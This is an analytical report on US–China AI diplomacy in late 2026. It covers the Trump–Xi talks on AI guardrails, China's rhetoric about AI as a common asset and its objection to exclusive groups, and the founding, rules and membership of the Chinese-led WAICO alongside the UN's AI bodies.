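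This was an economic pitch to the whole region, and it fits what Xi had been saying since at least July. Its timing alone, three days after San Francisco, does not show that it was a reply, though Xi had a suitable audience for one because five of the declaration's signatories (the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore) belong to APEC.

Xi and Trump met the next day for about an hour, their third meeting of the year. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Nothing in the welcome suggested that the declaration had offended Beijing.

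Three accounts of the conversation cover AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) summarises the account Trump gave to the American broadcaster NBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, after returning from the trip.

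| Account | On AI | On the declaration | On chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, 19 November | Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control | No mention | No mention |
| Trump, 19 November | He and Xi agreed that there should be minimum guardrails, which they did not define | No mention | No mention |
| Bessent, 20 November | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | No mention | Trump had taken a "very firm line" on what China may buy |

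The accounts are compatible but describe different degrees of commitment. Xinhua reports that Xi called for human control but does not say that Trump agreed. It also does not mention the military, although Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the trip's major achievements. Xinhua does report one agreement, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, but does not connect it to AI.

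Bessent's wording also leaves the scope of the commitment unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much smaller set. An air defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles might break a rule about any military decision but comply with one about major actions. Even the narrower version would go further than the Xi–Biden understanding of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

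The same day he endorsed guardrails, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could hold AI back. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treats this as the main contrast between the two presidents. This opposition probably limited what they could agree on more than the declaration did, since a president who objects to international rules on principle is unlikely to accept detailed ones from China.

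Bessent's remark about a firm line is the nearest thing to evidence that chips came up. He may have meant that Trump took that line with Xi, but the interviewer had also asked about differences within the administration, so he may only have been describing American policy. BigGo Finance reported no breakthrough on chip controls or China's rare earth supplies.

### The declaration with Russia

Xi, Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also met on 19 November, the first time that all three leaders had done so together. They issued a short text, which the Chinese government published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points do not mention AI:

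- The three countries committed to reforming the United Nations.
- They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
- They said that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
- They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

The last point could naturally have included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which China had already agreed to with Biden. But its absence reveals little about the San Francisco Declaration, because Russia has no part in the US–China dialogue on AI and the text is too short for an omission to mean much.

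### Timing and cause

There is no sign that China suspended the dialogue, lowered the level of the meeting, or made cooperation on safety conditional on changes to Pax Silica. It had suspended other talks with Washington in August 2022, when it halted climate talks and some military contacts after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

The agenda shrank after Bessent's speech on 10 November. He had expected an exchange on how to test models and further work on the incident channel, but neither government mentioned either subject in its account of the meeting. The declaration may have contributed, but other reasons are enough to explain the thin result. The channel had lacked basic details since September, Trump had never wanted many new rules, and the two presidents had only an hour, in which they also had to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran.

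The US Commerce Department took a more disruptive step on 16 November, the day Mao Ning gave her answer, when it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days earlier amid the espionage allegation. If the Shenzhen meeting had gone badly, it would have been almost impossible to tell how much the declaration, the chip restrictions and the Nvidia affair had each contributed. The meeting went ahead despite all three. A non-binding text that does not name China was unlikely to stop it when new restrictions with legal force did not.

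This is partly because the talks and the declaration deal with different subjects. The AI dialogue covers accidents, misuse and military control, while the declaration covers who supplies what to whom. Bessent defended the arrangement on CNBC, saying the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China has so far accepted this separation in practice, though its spokespeople object to the competition.

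A private complaint is still possible. Xinhua's summary left out military AI even though the other side considered it important, so the omission of the declaration is only weak evidence that nobody raised it. It is stronger evidence that neither government wanted a public quarrel over it. That would also explain why Mao Ning refused to say whether China would bring it up, since a yes would have turned a meeting China was hosting into a test of whether Xi could get Washington to back down.

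Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade is their main unfinished business. Reports differ on how much they settled in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance wrote that they had agreed to maintain the trade truce that expires in January, but Reuters reported that the truce's future and each country's planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports were still to be settled in Miami. On AI, the two leaders have yet to say what counts as an incident or what the minimum guardrails are.

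## What does China mean by a common asset and an exclusive group?

China mostly uses "common asset" to mean that every country should be free to develop and use AI without being hindered by another country. An exclusive group is a set of countries that together hinder others, either by withholding technology or by writing the rules without them. China has objected to exclusive groups in AI since 2023. It began calling AI an asset of humanity more recently, and none of its main statements on AI attaches a legal duty to the phrase.

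### How the wording developed

The objection to exclusive groups goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China issued on 20 October 2023. China's 2025 submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development reprints it in Chinese and English. In the Initiative, China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", Chinese officials' usual term for American sanctions and export controls. Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips three days earlier. Beijing had probably drafted most of the text by then, but the original controls were already a year old.

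Mao Ning was therefore right about exclusive groups when she said in November 2026 that China had "consistently" held this view, but she left out the end of the 2023 sentence. In 2023 China objected to groups that obstruct other countries, and the Chinese text is narrower still because it includes the word 恶意 ("maliciously"), which the English omits. A club that shared research among its members and hindered nobody would have been acceptable under that wording. In Mao's version, an exclusive group is wrong whatever it does. Pax Silica picks its members but has so far withheld little from outsiders, so it is unacceptable by her standard but might be acceptable by the older one. She may only have been shortening a familiar line, so the omission is not enough to establish a change of policy.

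China has been less consistent about "common asset". In 2023 it called AI "a new area of human development" and said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use it. In the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 26 July 2025, it called AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists call something a public good if nobody can stop others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A model that anyone may download comes close to this definition, but a chip does not. The Chinese version of the plan is more cautious than the English, with wording that means AI "can also be" (也可以是) a public good.

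Chinese diplomats generally use "public good" for something that a major power provides to the world. Xi Jinping used it this way in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he said that China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, English text in China Daily, 2026). If China provides these goods, it also decides what to provide, which is quite different from saying that everyone already owns them.

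The 2025 plan has no clause against exclusive groups or ideological lines. It asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" without suggesting who put them up. China was proposing WAICO that month and seeking members, which may explain the milder tone.

China repeated these complaints in 2026. On 5 June a reporter asked Mao about the risk that US–China rivalry would intensify bloc confrontation. Zhao Jia (2026), in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, translated her as saying that AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers". In a white paper published later that month, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, the Chinese government objected to countries going around the UN, urging them to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel". Orange Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that the white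 paper treats AI and outer space as new frontiers and calls for the UN to have the central role in governing both.

On 16 July the spokesperson Lin Jian again objected to ideological lines, but paired this with "technological blockade" instead of exclusive groups, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). Xi spoke the next day and mentioned neither exclusive groups nor ideological lines, but he called AI "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". Mao's answer in November combined this idea with the objection from 2023.

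Xi argues that AI belongs to humanity because humanity made it. He began the speech with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where the field got its name, and credited scientists "from around the world" with the progress since then. The argument has some merit, since today's models learn from text written by people in many countries. But most inventions build on shared knowledge, and patent law still lets inventors own what they add.

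By September, China had shifted its emphasis to risk. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone when he was asked about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI development. The headline of Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) comes from his answer.

| Date and occasion | How China describes AI | What China objects to |
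|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2023, Global AI Governance Initiative | "a new area of human development" | Ideological lines, exclusive groups that obstruct others, supply chain disruption |
| 26 July 2025, Global AI Governance Action Plan | "an international public good" | Technology barriers |
| 5 June 2026, Mao Ning | "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" | Competition and confrontation |
| June 2026, white paper | A new frontier that needs rules | Going around the UN |
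| 16 July 2026, Lin Jian | "an open and inclusive technology" | Ideological lines, "technological blockade" |
| 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping | "an invaluable asset" | "Overstretching" national security, putting one country's security above that of others |
| 15 September 2026, Guo Jiakun | A technology that needs stronger safeguards | Relying on one country or company for solutions |
| 16 November 2026, Mao Ning | "a shared asset of humanity" | Ideological lines, exclusive groups |

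China's support for openness and a large UN role changes little over these three years. But China uses a different noun for AI nearly every time, which would be odd if it were trying to establish a legal category.

### What a common asset would commit anyone to

"Common asset" could mean a legal status, a claim to equal access, or a diplomatic slogan. Each would ask something different of Chinese companies.

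The obvious model for a legal status is the "common heritage" rule for the deep seabed in the Law of the Sea convention. No country may claim the deep seabed, and a company that wants to mine there needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority. Under the convention's basic scheme, the company proposes an area large enough for two mines, and the authority reserves one of the two sites for developing countries. The convention also provides for sharing the proceeds. If AI had a similar status, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, might need an international body's permission to train a large model and have to set aside some of its compute or revenue for poorer countries.

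China has not proposed treating AI as the common heritage of mankind, the legal doctrine that applies to the deep seabed. Under its 2025 plan, public bodies that use AI are to respect patents and software copyrights, which implies that somebody owns the technology. Chinese organisations hold seabed exploration contracts, so Beijing knows the doctrine well and could have invoked it.

Mao's answer to an accusation of theft is further evidence against this reading. On 9 September 2026 the French news agency AFP told her that a US cyber defence agency had accused DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, of stealing the capabilities of American models. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), she called the allegations false and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.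 She did not reply that there was nothing to steal, as she could have if AI were common property, or dispute that an American company's model was its own.

Equal access fits the texts better, but it could mean either that each country may develop AI and others must not obstruct it, or that countries with the technology must supply it to those without. China's 2023 wording on "equal rights to develop and use AI" supports the first, weaker reading. The English text of the Initiative also "calls for" sharing knowledge and open-source technology, which sounds like the stronger reading, but the Chinese verb, 鼓励, means "encourage".

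The 2025 plan calls for the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources" and doesn't say who decides what is sensitive. Presumably each government does. The United States could accept that wording without changing any of its rules, since it already restricts advanced chips as sensitive.

Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, came closest to the stronger sense at a UN-linked meeting in Xi'an in August. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) repeated Xi's phrase about an invaluable asset and concluded that openness was an "inherent and defining feature" of AI. He wanted countries to encourage open source, keep supply chains stable and "break resource bottlenecks for all countries".

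Under the stronger sense, DeepSeek would have to keep releasing its best models for download even if selling access became more profitable. Huawei would have to offer its AI chips abroad on much the same terms as at home, and Chinese refiners would have to sell rare earths to American buyers. The weaker sense would bind only the Chinese government, which could not block these companies' sales in order to hold another country back. China's own export controls are the obvious test of whether it accepts that limit.

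One reading is that these phrases are a slogan and require nothing of anybody. The texts give this reading some support, because they set no enforceable duties or penalties. Public goods also cost money, and Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) questions whether Beijing will commit the resources to match its ambitions. Still, when a government repeats a slogan for years, others can quote it back. At the September briefing, Xinhua asked Mao about critics who accuse China of "pulling up the ladder" on other developing countries. A question from the state news agency gives a spokesperson a chance to make a point, so the ministry evidently thought the charge worth rebutting.

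On balance, China's texts support equal access in the weaker sense. The phrase "common asset" sounds more generous, which is useful in diplomacy, but the texts make only a political claim against interference and encourage sharing without requiring it.

### What makes a group exclusive

Chinese officials complained about "small circles" well before they applied the phrase to AI. Xi warned against them in a speech to the World Economic Forum in January 2021. Later that year the Foreign Ministry used similar language about the Quad, and the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the AUKUS defence pact by objecting to exclusionary blocs and ideological prejudice. In 2022, when the United States was promoting a semiconductor group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, often called Chip 4, China's Commerce Ministry said any such arrangement should be inclusive and open.

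The Quad and AUKUS are largely about security and Chip 4 was about industry, but China made much the same complaint each time, that the United States was organising other countries against it. China does not seem to object to selective membership alone. At the launch of the June white paper, Zhao Haibing, an official from China's economic planning agency, attacked "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development". Quartz reported that the alternatives he praised included China's AI partnerships within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group. In both groups, existing members decide whom to admit. China would presumably answer that neither group is directed against anyone, so "exclusive" in Chinese usage depends more on whom a group targets than on how it admits members.

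In AI, the phrase covers two grievances, about access to technology and about having a say in the rules. China's delegation to the OPCW, the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, raised both in its 2025 statement *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, which said that a few countries must not monopolise the "development and governance" of AI (人工智能发展和治理). Chinese officials have since extended the complaint to companies. In September 2026, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin warned against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI resources, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

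Either grievance can arise without the other. American export controls keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers but set no international rules on AI. The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, drew up a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 without most of the world's involvement, but the code did not restrict anyone's access to AI products.

According to Quartz, members at the G7 summit in France in June 2026 debated a plan to give access to American AI systems only to countries they considered trustworthy allies. China was not invited to the summit. Under such a plan, a country outside the group could lose access to the technology and have no say in what counts as "trustworthy".

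Being left out of rule-making and being denied chips are separate problems. A seat in a rule-making body would not get China any Nvidia chips, and a country that can buy all the chips it wants may still have no influence over the rules. It suits China to use one phrase for both, because many countries feel left out of rule-making, while the American chip controls are aimed above all at China. A government that agrees with the first complaint can then appear to support the second.

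### What state media added in November

On 24 November, Science and Technology Daily expanded Mao's short answer into a full argument in Zhang Mengran's *正听丨《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (2026) for Chinese readers and *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* for foreign readers. A short video text followed the next day.

The newspaper gave a more practical reason for calling AI a "common asset" than Xi's appeal to collective wisdom. It argued that a mature AI system may combine algorithmic frameworks from North America, manufacturing from East Asia, governance expertise from Europe and uses developed in emerging markets. On this view, AI is common because people make it in many places, and dividing the supply chain would raise costs for everyone. This argument is better than the one based on AI's origins because it describes how the industry works now. But Washington cites the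 same dependence between countries as its reason for wanting suppliers it trusts.

The commentary also goes further than the ministry on duties, arguing that a country with stronger technology has a greater responsibility to provide "open, stable and predictable public goods". The newspaper addressed this to the United States, but by the same reasoning China, as the second AI power, would have almost as great a responsibility. Earlier, the commentary said that China would not "surrender control over critical technologies and capabilities to others". Most governments would agree with that, including the ten that signed the San Francisco Declaration.

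The Chinese and English versions use the Elcano Royal Institute's analysis of Pax Silica differently. In the Chinese version, Zhang says Elcano saw the original declaration as a non-binding political signal, not a set of new policies. The English version quotes Elcano as calling it a statement of principles that can't yet be carried out but is meant to guide later cooperation. The Chinese version makes the initiative sound less likely to lead to anything.

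Both versions call Pax Silica feeble, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation of a blockade in the newspaper's video text. The newspaper also cited a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China) are "joining everything" instead of choosing sides. That finding is awkward for a complaint about closed blocs, because it suggests that joining one group has not kept countries out of others.

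### Whose interests the language serves

Many Western observers think China calls AI a common asset because it wants restrictions lifted. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, presented Xi's July speech as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. The headline on the Associated Press report by Ng and Chan described Xi as chiding the United States for restricting technology sharing.

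On 16 July the Chinese broadcaster CCTV put two versions of this criticism to Lin Jian. One was that China was courting developing countries to gain the upper hand over Washington, and the other was The Economist's claim that China's open-source AI is a trap. Lin replied with general principles and did not address either charge. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) called the magazine's claim a smear and quoted the economist Song Yang on China's "people-centered approach", which does not answer that claim either.

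The criticism is convincing as an account of China's motives. China introduced the 2023 wording after a year of chip controls, and used it to condemn the methods Washington was using. But a country can have a selfish reason for making a fair complaint, so exclusive groups may still harm others, whatever China's motive.

A different criticism concerns state control of information. In the 2023 Initiative, China insisted that suppliers of AI obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and it opposed using AI to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". China's own 2023 measures on generative AI, which Sun cited as an example of attention to safety, require services open to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power. A foreign chatbot that gave users in China a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings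 would probably break these rules, and Beijing could describe it as interference.

China's texts give rights mainly to countries. "Equal rights to develop and use AI" protects a government from foreign obstruction but does not entitle citizens to an uncensored model. In China's defence, most governments expect foreign companies to follow local law, and the European Union enforces this strictly. Sun's argument that AI should not reflect "the culture of one country only" will also appeal to people whose languages American models handle badly. But the sovereignty principle has no stated limit, so it covers censorship as well as the protection of minority languages.

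China usually answers these criticisms by saying that developing countries share its complaint. It often cites a resolution it sponsored on building AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. The resolution calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. But the United States joined the consensus, so the adoption cannot show that the other countries were condemning American export controls.

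Better evidence comes from a UN advisory body, which reported in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them developing, were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. China had joined two of the seven, the G20's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The complaint about rule-making therefore has a basis, but many poorer countries have more reason to make it than China does.

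China's complaint about technology is harder to apply to developing countries. Many of them lack compute mainly because they cannot afford the chips or the electricity, and lifting American controls on China would not directly change that. Some may also count China among the countries that have too much of the world's compute. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Quartz, found that the United States and China together have nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity.

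## What does China propose instead?

China wants governments to deal with AI through bodies open to every country. It calls the United Nations the main channel, has founded WAICO to work alongside it, and offers training to developing countries. WAICO's membership rules are more open than those of Pax Silica, but in November 2026 China was still setting the organisation up. China has not yet delivered much of the help it has announced, and neither WAICO nor the UN's AI bodies can supply countries with chips or give orders to companies.

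### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). He presented it with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Carnegie Endowment described as a thirteen-point road map. The same day, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a meeting that all countries were welcome to help prepare the organisation and that China would support the UN "in playing the core role" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2025).

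Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea that November. In June 2026, a month before the signing, China was still preparing the organisation and inviting others to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

*China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes WAICO as a response to Pax Silica. The timing weakens this interpretation, because Li proposed WAICO nearly five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, though China may have sped up the work once WAICO had a rival.

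Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Russia sent a deputy chief of the presidential staff, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi announced the new body the next day, and the state news agency reported it under the headline *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The headline overstates how collective the effort was, since China proposed the organisation, hosted the signing and will house the headquarters.

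Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, several of them through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, lists all 37 countries by region in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

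| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
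| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was counting 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

The list includes no member of the G7 or the European Union, nor does it include India. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By ordinary population figures, they have closer to two-fifths of the world's people, and China alone accounts for more than 40 per cent of those people.

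The agreement signed in July may have "established" WAICO in the diplomatic sense, but it takes effect only after three countries have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Guo said that China was the first to ratify and spoke of getting the organisation to operate as a real entity, so at that point the agreement still needed two more ratifications.

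### What the agreement provides

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, as Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explained in an article-by-article review. Its aims are to make AI available to everyone, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, create a non-discriminatory environment for development, and deal with risks together. To pursue them, the organisation may:

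- run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members;
- help members build their capacity in AI;
- coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards;
- support joint research and open-source development;
- promote global governance of AI in step with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

The work on technical standards may matter most. A standard can settle how developers test a model or how two systems exchange data, and a company whose products already meet it has a head start. RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, puts standards first among WAICO's main functions in its summary *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). If members adopt standards that Chinese companies already follow, Chinese products will fit their systems more easily than American ones, even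 if no member bans American products.

A Council of the member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects its chairperson with attention to geographical balance. It may act only if two-thirds of the members are present, and it has to try for consensus first. If it can't reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision.

Magliveras is right to worry about how few votes this could take, though his arithmetic is slightly off. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes, not the 13 he gives. With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and the majority 18, so fewer than half of the members could decide for everyone. He also says that if the organisation started with only three members, two would form a quorum and one vote would suffice. In fact, both would have to agree, unless one abstained and the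 Council did not count the abstention as a vote.

These rules don't give China a veto, so a coalition of other members could outvote it in WAICO. By contrast, in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another international body that China founded, China has about a quarter of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone.

WAICO's members pay annual contributions according to their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, though the Council may also consider how rich each country is. Magliveras could not see why the drafters had chosen the postal model, but it does offer a ready-made scale with a special class for the poorest countries. WAICO may also earn money from its projects and accept donations from outside governments, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A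 Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the body that recommends technical standards for AI, if the members allow it. Members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

### How closed WAICO is

The agreement opens membership to all states and sets no conditions. The Council must approve each application, so existing members could in theory reject a country they disliked. But applicants do have a procedure to follow, which Pax Silica does not offer. The Council may also admit non-members as observers.

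WAICO is in principle open to all, but Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has almost no chance of joining. Membership is limited to states, and Beijing does not accept that Taiwan is one. Pax Silica has at least received Taiwan as a guest. Most international organisations exclude Taiwan for the same reason, but the exclusion is still based on Taiwan's status rather than its conduct.

WAICO does not deprive outsiders of anything. It keeps no list of restricted goods, and a platform that matches buyers and sellers among members would be an ordinary benefit of membership. Members also appear free to deal with whomever they like. Kazakhstan, for example, has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Pax Silica Declaration.

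By these tests, WAICO is clearly more open than Pax Silica in its membership and about as open on the other two. But it deserves only limited credit for this, because an organisation with no scarce technology to share and no secrets to protect has little to lose from open admission. Pax Silica's members have more reason to be selective if they do share advanced technology with one another, as they have said they will try to.

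### The case that it is a Chinese-led bloc

The main complaint against WAICO is that China leads it. Magliveras calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state". Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes a fuller argument in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. He regards WAICO as one of several parallel institutions that China leads and uses to promote "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet and digital technology within its territory.

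Caster's argument holds even if WAICO never becomes powerful. An institution that trains officials, brings governments together and sets standards can gradually change what those governments consider normal, and they may then defend the same practices in more influential organisations. On this account, WAICO would succeed if its members went to the UN already agreeing with China, even if the Council never took an important vote.

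Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, gives a more modest account in the same collection. She thinks WAICO mostly brings together work that China already does with individual countries. She expects it to give China more partners, regular supporters at the UN and new openings for its technology, but thinks Chinese standards will spread more through the equipment and models that countries adopt than through WAICO's documents. That route does seem more likely, at least for the next few years, because WAICO has few means of making governments follow a document, while a ministry that has built its services on a Chinese model will find it expensive to switch.

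China replies that any country can join. Two days after the signing, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said that China "welcomes all countries to join", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). Guo repeated the invitation in October and November. The agreement supports this claim. Western governments have also joined a Chinese-founded body before, when Britain, France and Germany became founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank despite American disapproval.

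China invites every country to join, but it may still court only some. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that a Chinese official said privately that Beijing planned to expand the membership greatly, mostly with countries of the Global South. Magliveras doubts that the EU would ever want to join, because it already has its own AI law. But WAICO demands no particular legislation, so that law would not prevent the EU from joining. Russia's presence among the founders and European governments' distrust of China are better reasons for doubt.

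The reply also doesn't address Caster's worry about leadership. An organisation can admit everyone and still do mainly what its founder wants. SESEC, which is more sympathetic to WAICO than Caster is, leaves open whether it will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. In August, WAICO had not yet settled its leadership. The nationality of the Secretariat's head, China's share of the budget, and whether the Council ever decides something that Beijing opposes will be much better evidence of China's control than the list of signatories.

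It is therefore fair to call WAICO "Chinese-led" so far, but too early to call it a "bloc", because its members have not yet had the chance to act together.

### Training delivered and training promised

For many developing countries, the most attractive part of China's offer is capacity-building, which covers training, equipment and advice. In September 2024, China set out its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All and promised to hold ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

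A recent example of what China has delivered is a workshop at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026. Global Times reported that representatives of 37 countries came for discussions and site visits. WAICO also had 37 signatories at the time, but the Chinese government ran the workshop, and there is no indication that it invited only WAICO members. The attendance figure counts countries rather than people, so it gives little idea of how much training took place.

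Liu Bin told the participants that capacity-building should help developing countries acquire "underlying capabilities" of their own, rather than have one side give things to the other. Six days of talks and visits can do little to build such capabilities. They can help an official understand the technology, ask suppliers better questions and learn whom to contact in Beijing, and those contacts are also useful to China.

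In July 2026 Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Chatham House reports that China plans to provide them through cooperation centres linked to the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Xi also promised an AI system for weather warnings, according to Blablová.

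If China divided the 5,000 places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main grouping of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year for five years. That could matter a good deal to a small ministry in Lesotho or Dominica with no AI specialists, but hardly at all to Brazil or Indonesia. Their value also depends on what counts as a place. A one-week visit and a master's degree would each count as one, but only the degree would train somebody to build AI systems.

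China released a progress report on the 2024 plan in October 2026, at a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Reporters asked Guo about the report on 26 October. According to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), he claimed that the global system could not become fairer unless the Global South as a whole became more capable, and he invited more countries to join WAICO. His reply, as reported, included no count of courses or trainees.

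Guo went further in his answer than China usually does, saying that all countries have a right to the "foundational capabilities" they need to develop AI independently. China's earlier texts mostly claimed a right to develop AI without obstruction. A right to the capabilities themselves would help far more in a country that cannot afford a data centre, but only if somebody had a duty to provide them, and Guo did not say who would have that duty.

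The training programme exists, but there is more evidence of meetings than of results. A useful account would give the number of people trained, the length of their courses and what they were doing a year later.

### The United Nations route

Chinese officials say none of this is meant to replace the UN. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry said China had always supported the UN as the "primary channel" for governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). WAICO's agreement commits it to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and SESEC lists support for the UN among its three priorities.

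WAICO is nonetheless a separate organisation with its own treaty, members and budget. China founded it a month after its white paper objected to countries bypassing the UN. China can answer that WAICO does practical work that the UN does not. Guterres gave this some support in Shanghai when he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. But Washington could defend most of its own groups in the same way.

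The UN has a new expert panel and a new annual meeting on AI. Governments agreed on both in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. They settled the details in Resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms as individuals, not government representatives. The Secretary-General nominates them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and publish a yearly summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For instance, the panel could report how often models give dangerous medical advice, but it could not tell governments to ban the models from hospitals.

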